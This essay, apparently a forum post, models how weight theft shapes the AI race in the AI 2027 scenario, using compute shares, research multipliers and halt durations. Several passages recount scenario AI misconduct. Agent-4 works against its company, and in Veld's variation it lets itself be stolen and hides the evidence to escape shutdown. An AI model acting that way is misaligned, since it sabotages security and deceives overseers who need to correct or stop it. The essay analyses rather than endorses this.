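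"Half the pace" is ambiguous. If it compares the two companies on the same date, some of the difference comes from DeepCent's weaker AI. DeepCent's multiplier of 10, against OpenBrain's 25, would by itself reduce its pace to 40% of OpenBrain's, so with equally good AI DeepCent would be at least as fast. That is hard to reconcile with the story, in which DeepCent is slower mainly because it lacks compute. Taking s as 0.5 fits the later events better. A thief at that speed falls half a month further behind every month, which matches the growth in DeepCent's lag from two months in September to three in November. With diminishing returns, s would be 0.71 and the lag would reach about 2.6 months.

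DeepCent can't reach any target first at either speed. With s at 0.5 and no further thefts, it would reach superintelligence 21 months after the theft and 11 months after OpenBrain.

The story leaves out several things that would matter in a real case. It doesn't describe DeepCent's researchers, even though in June 2027 OpenBrain's research would still slow by half without its human staff. It doesn't show how DeepCent splits its compute between research and other uses. And OpenBrain makes every breakthrough the story names, so DeepCent never gets ahead by luck or by trying something different.

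### What the weights and the spy contributed

The stolen weights alone can't explain why DeepCent is only two months behind in August. If DeepCent starts using Agent-2 in March at half speed, it does two and a half months' worth of OpenBrain's work by August. OpenBrain has done six months' worth since the theft, so DeepCent should be at least three and a half months behind.

The other month and a half presumably came from espionage. Chinese spies had been taking OpenBrain's methods, and sometimes its code, for years before the theft. One of them stayed in place until August 2027, and China learned the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. If s is 0.71, these later secrets need to account for only about half a month.

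In a rough comparison, DeepCent's six-month lag in February would have grown to nine months by August if it had stolen nothing and worked at half OpenBrain's speed. The stolen weights cut that to three and a half months, and the secrets it stole later cut it to two.

Removing the last spy takes a long time. Dean expects about 2,000 OpenBrain employees to have access to important secrets in 2026. He thinks at least one spy would probably remain even after the company cut that number to 200, and expects the last spy to lose access as the number falls to about 100. From then on, DeepCent has to train its own models, and its lag grows.

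OpenBrain also protects its later weights. A forum commenter who had reviewed the scenario before its release guessed that China would have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 too, or at least the results of their later training. More thefts would have kept DeepCent closer, but at half OpenBrain's speed it still couldn't have overtaken OpenBrain.

### Changing one assumption at a time

In September 2027 OpenBrain is about three months from superintelligence. If DeepCent is two months further back, measured at OpenBrain's pace, it has five months of work left at that pace and must be more than 1.67 times as fast as OpenBrain to arrive first. The table assumes that research speed is proportional to compute.

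| Change in September 2027 | Thief's relative speed (s) | OpenBrain needs | DeepCent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 3 months | 10 months |
| OpenBrain's research compute halves | 1 | 6 months | 10 months |
| DeepCent's share of world compute doubles | 1 | 3 months | 5 months |
| Both | 2 | 6 months | 5 months |

If OpenBrain gave half its research compute to customers, the two companies would be equally fast, and DeepCent would stay behind. Doubling DeepCent's compute would have the same effect on s, but China couldn't do this by pooling chips, because it has only 10% of the world's compute in total. An invasion of Taiwan, which Chinese hawks want to consider, wouldn't quickly give DeepCent more chips either.

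Either change alone leaves OpenBrain ahead, though a thief as fast as OpenBrain could win with some luck. Both changes together put DeepCent a month ahead. With an exponent of 0.5, OpenBrain would still win by about three weeks.

A halt is a more immediate danger. In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its new model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and wants to stop using it. The company's leaders are reluctant because DeepCent is "just two months behind". How long a halt they could afford depends on what that phrase means:

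- If DeepCent needs two calendar months to reach OpenBrain's present level, a halt of a little over two months puts it in front.
- If DeepCent is behind by two months of OpenBrain's work, it needs four months at half pace, so the halt has to last a little over four.

The multipliers favour the longer figure. DeepCent's multiplier in August is 10, which is what OpenBrain's was in June, two months earlier.

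Even then, DeepCent's lead would be temporary unless superintelligence was very close, because OpenBrain would be twice as fast as DeepCent once it resumed work. For DeepCent to reach superintelligence first, the halt would have to last more than seven months on the second reading, or more than five on the first.

The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3 and have it design a more trustworthy system, not halt research completely. OpenBrain's multiplier was 25 in August, before Agent-4, and is 50 with it, so going back would roughly halve the speed of its research. OpenBrain would then be moving about as fast as DeepCent, and the gap between them would stay about the same. The leaders' objection is stronger against the second part of the plan, because replacing Agent-4 with a less capable system means giving up progress OpenBrain has already made.

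### When the victim gives up its model

That happens in the story's slowdown ending. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain then shuts down Agent-4 and spends October training a model it can monitor more easily. The new model has a multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. OpenBrain had passed 20 between June and August, so the switch sets it back by two to four months of progress. DeepCent has caught up by December, sooner than a four-month halt would have allowed, because OpenBrain has lost earlier progress as well as time.

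OpenBrain regains the lead through compute. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the main projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. American cyberattacks and DeepCent's precautions against them slow DeepCent by 25% at first and later by 40%.

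OpenBrain has recovered surprisingly little of its lead by February 2028, when its multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. OpenBrain's multiplier has risen tenfold in about three months, and at that rate the difference is less than two weeks of its progress. With a fifth of OpenBrain's compute, DeepCent should have fallen about a month behind since December, even with an exponent of 0.5. Perhaps OpenBrain gave up much of its advantage by adopting a safer design. The multipliers may also be too rough to support this comparison, since the AI Futures Project calls them highly uncertain.

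The thief does get ahead in a later variation, Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026). China steals Agent-2 as before and then steals Agent-4 in October 2027. Agent-4 helps run OpenBrain's cybersecurity and expects the company to shut it down, so it lets the second theft succeed and hides the evidence. Later that month the President, who doesn't know about the theft, orders OpenBrain to stop running Agent-4 because it is probably misaligned. By early November the United States is behind China for the first time.

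Equal acceleration depends on both sides using the same model, and in Veld's story the victim of the theft stops using it. DeepCent soon freezes its copies of Agent-4 too, because it fears sabotage, but by then its own model is nearly as capable, thanks to Agent-4's ideas. The President knew that America might lose the race if it shut Agent-4 down. That risk would have been much clearer if the President had also known that China had a copy, but Agent-4 would have been no safer to run.

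### The same case with late-2026 figures

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast dates several times since publishing the story, sometimes to earlier dates and sometimes to later ones. At publication, 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI in its forecasts, but its median dates were somewhat later. *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July.

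The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that, if METR's estimates for Anthropic are right, AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario depicts for five months later.

On those estimates, the best model a thief could take today would be nearly as useful as the one stolen in the story. The story's multipliers apply only to better methods, which it assumes account for half of normal AI progress, with more compute supplying the other half. The overall speed-up of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derive for Anthropic would therefore mean that methods are improving about 2.4 times as fast as normal, compared with 2 times with Agent-1 and 3 times with Agent-2 in the story. This estimate is uncertain. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口*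 (2026), a Chinese news report, METR's central figure of 1.9 for Anthropic's total acceleration has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

These revisions change how long the race might last, but not s. The length of the race matters only if the thief is faster than the victim.

AI 2027 estimates that China has about 12% of the world's compute in mid-2026. As before, a national project that pooled two-thirds of it would have 8% of the world total. The table shows who would be first to reach a target twelve months of the victim's work beyond the stolen version, and by how much. In a fast start, d and h are half a month each. In a slow start, d is four months and h is three.

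| Victim's share of world compute | Returns to compute | Thief's relative speed (s) | Fast start | Slow start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Proportional | 0.40 | Victim by 19 months | Victim by 25 months |
| 20% | Exponent of 0.5 | 0.63 | Victim by 8 months | Victim by 14 months |
| 5% | Exponent of 0.5 | 1.26 | Thief by 1.5 months | Victim by 4.5 months |
| 5% | Proportional | 1.60 | Thief by 3.5 months | Victim by 2.5 months |

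The results therefore range from the victim leading by two years to the thief leading by more than three months, before accounting for luck. The longest leads are probably overestimates, because published research and further leaks would shorten them, as they do in the story. Who leads depends mainly on how much compute the victim has. The low figure of 5% is the bottom of the AI Futures Project's 2024 range for OpenAI and may well be out of date.

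A different estimate of China's compute would change the last two rows. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, says in his Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that America has ten times as much compute as China, double the ratio the AI Futures Project had assumed. If America has 75% of the world's compute, two-thirds of China's would be 5% of the world total. A victim with 5% would be as fast as the thief and would stay ahead.

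### What a shorter lead costs

OpenBrain stays ahead in the race ending, but the theft still does great harm by shortening its lead. If DeepCent had still been six months behind in September 2027, and half as fast, OpenBrain could have stopped work for a year before DeepCent caught up. The theft cuts the lead to two months, so OpenBrain can stop for only about four. A retreat like the one in the slowdown ending, which set OpenBrain back two to four months, would have used up only part of a six-month lead. The shorter lead lets the people who want to keep using Agent-4 argue that caution would let China win. In the race ending they win the vote 6–4, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

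Leopold Aschenbrenner fears the same loss of caution if a lead shrinks from years to a month or two, and thinks the danger of self-destruction is greatest in such a close race. He also warns that Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal the same models. The developer might then have several dangerous rivals close behind it, and an agreement with China would not bind any of them.

In the discussion with Ryan Greenblatt and tlevin, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suspected that theft might calm a race by letting countries check on their rivals. He guessed that the best arrangement might be for major nations to have access to each other's models. Suppose two countries are equally matched, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If falling behind would be terrible, each will invest more to guard against it. The other will notice and do the same.

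Habryka also argued that theft reduces the reward for racing, since a rival can soon copy the result. When someone suggested that countries could instead let each other query their models without handing over the weights, Habryka replied that it would be very hard to know whether a rival was offering its most powerful model.

He was not confident in any of this, and agreed that it was "very scary" for more of the world's resources to go into AI research with the best models. tlevin pointed out that a country with several thousand nuclear weapons gains almost nothing from building more, whereas a country that obtains a powerful model and doesn't use it to build a better one may fall far behind. This objection seems strong when the model can automate research.

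Greenblatt thought a larger American lead would improve the US negotiating position, but AI 2027 gives some reason to doubt that this would produce an agreement. In the race ending, China is three months behind in November 2027 and offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop when it is winning. Parity doesn't bring a quick agreement either. In the slowdown ending, the two sides are level in December, and their diplomats still achieve nothing because neither government wants to be seen giving in.

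The story also doesn't test Habryka's proposal, because only China gets to see its rival's model. China loses sight of that model in August, when the Americans catch its last spy. China's hawks then call for action against Taiwan, and its doves suggest trying harder to steal the weights again.
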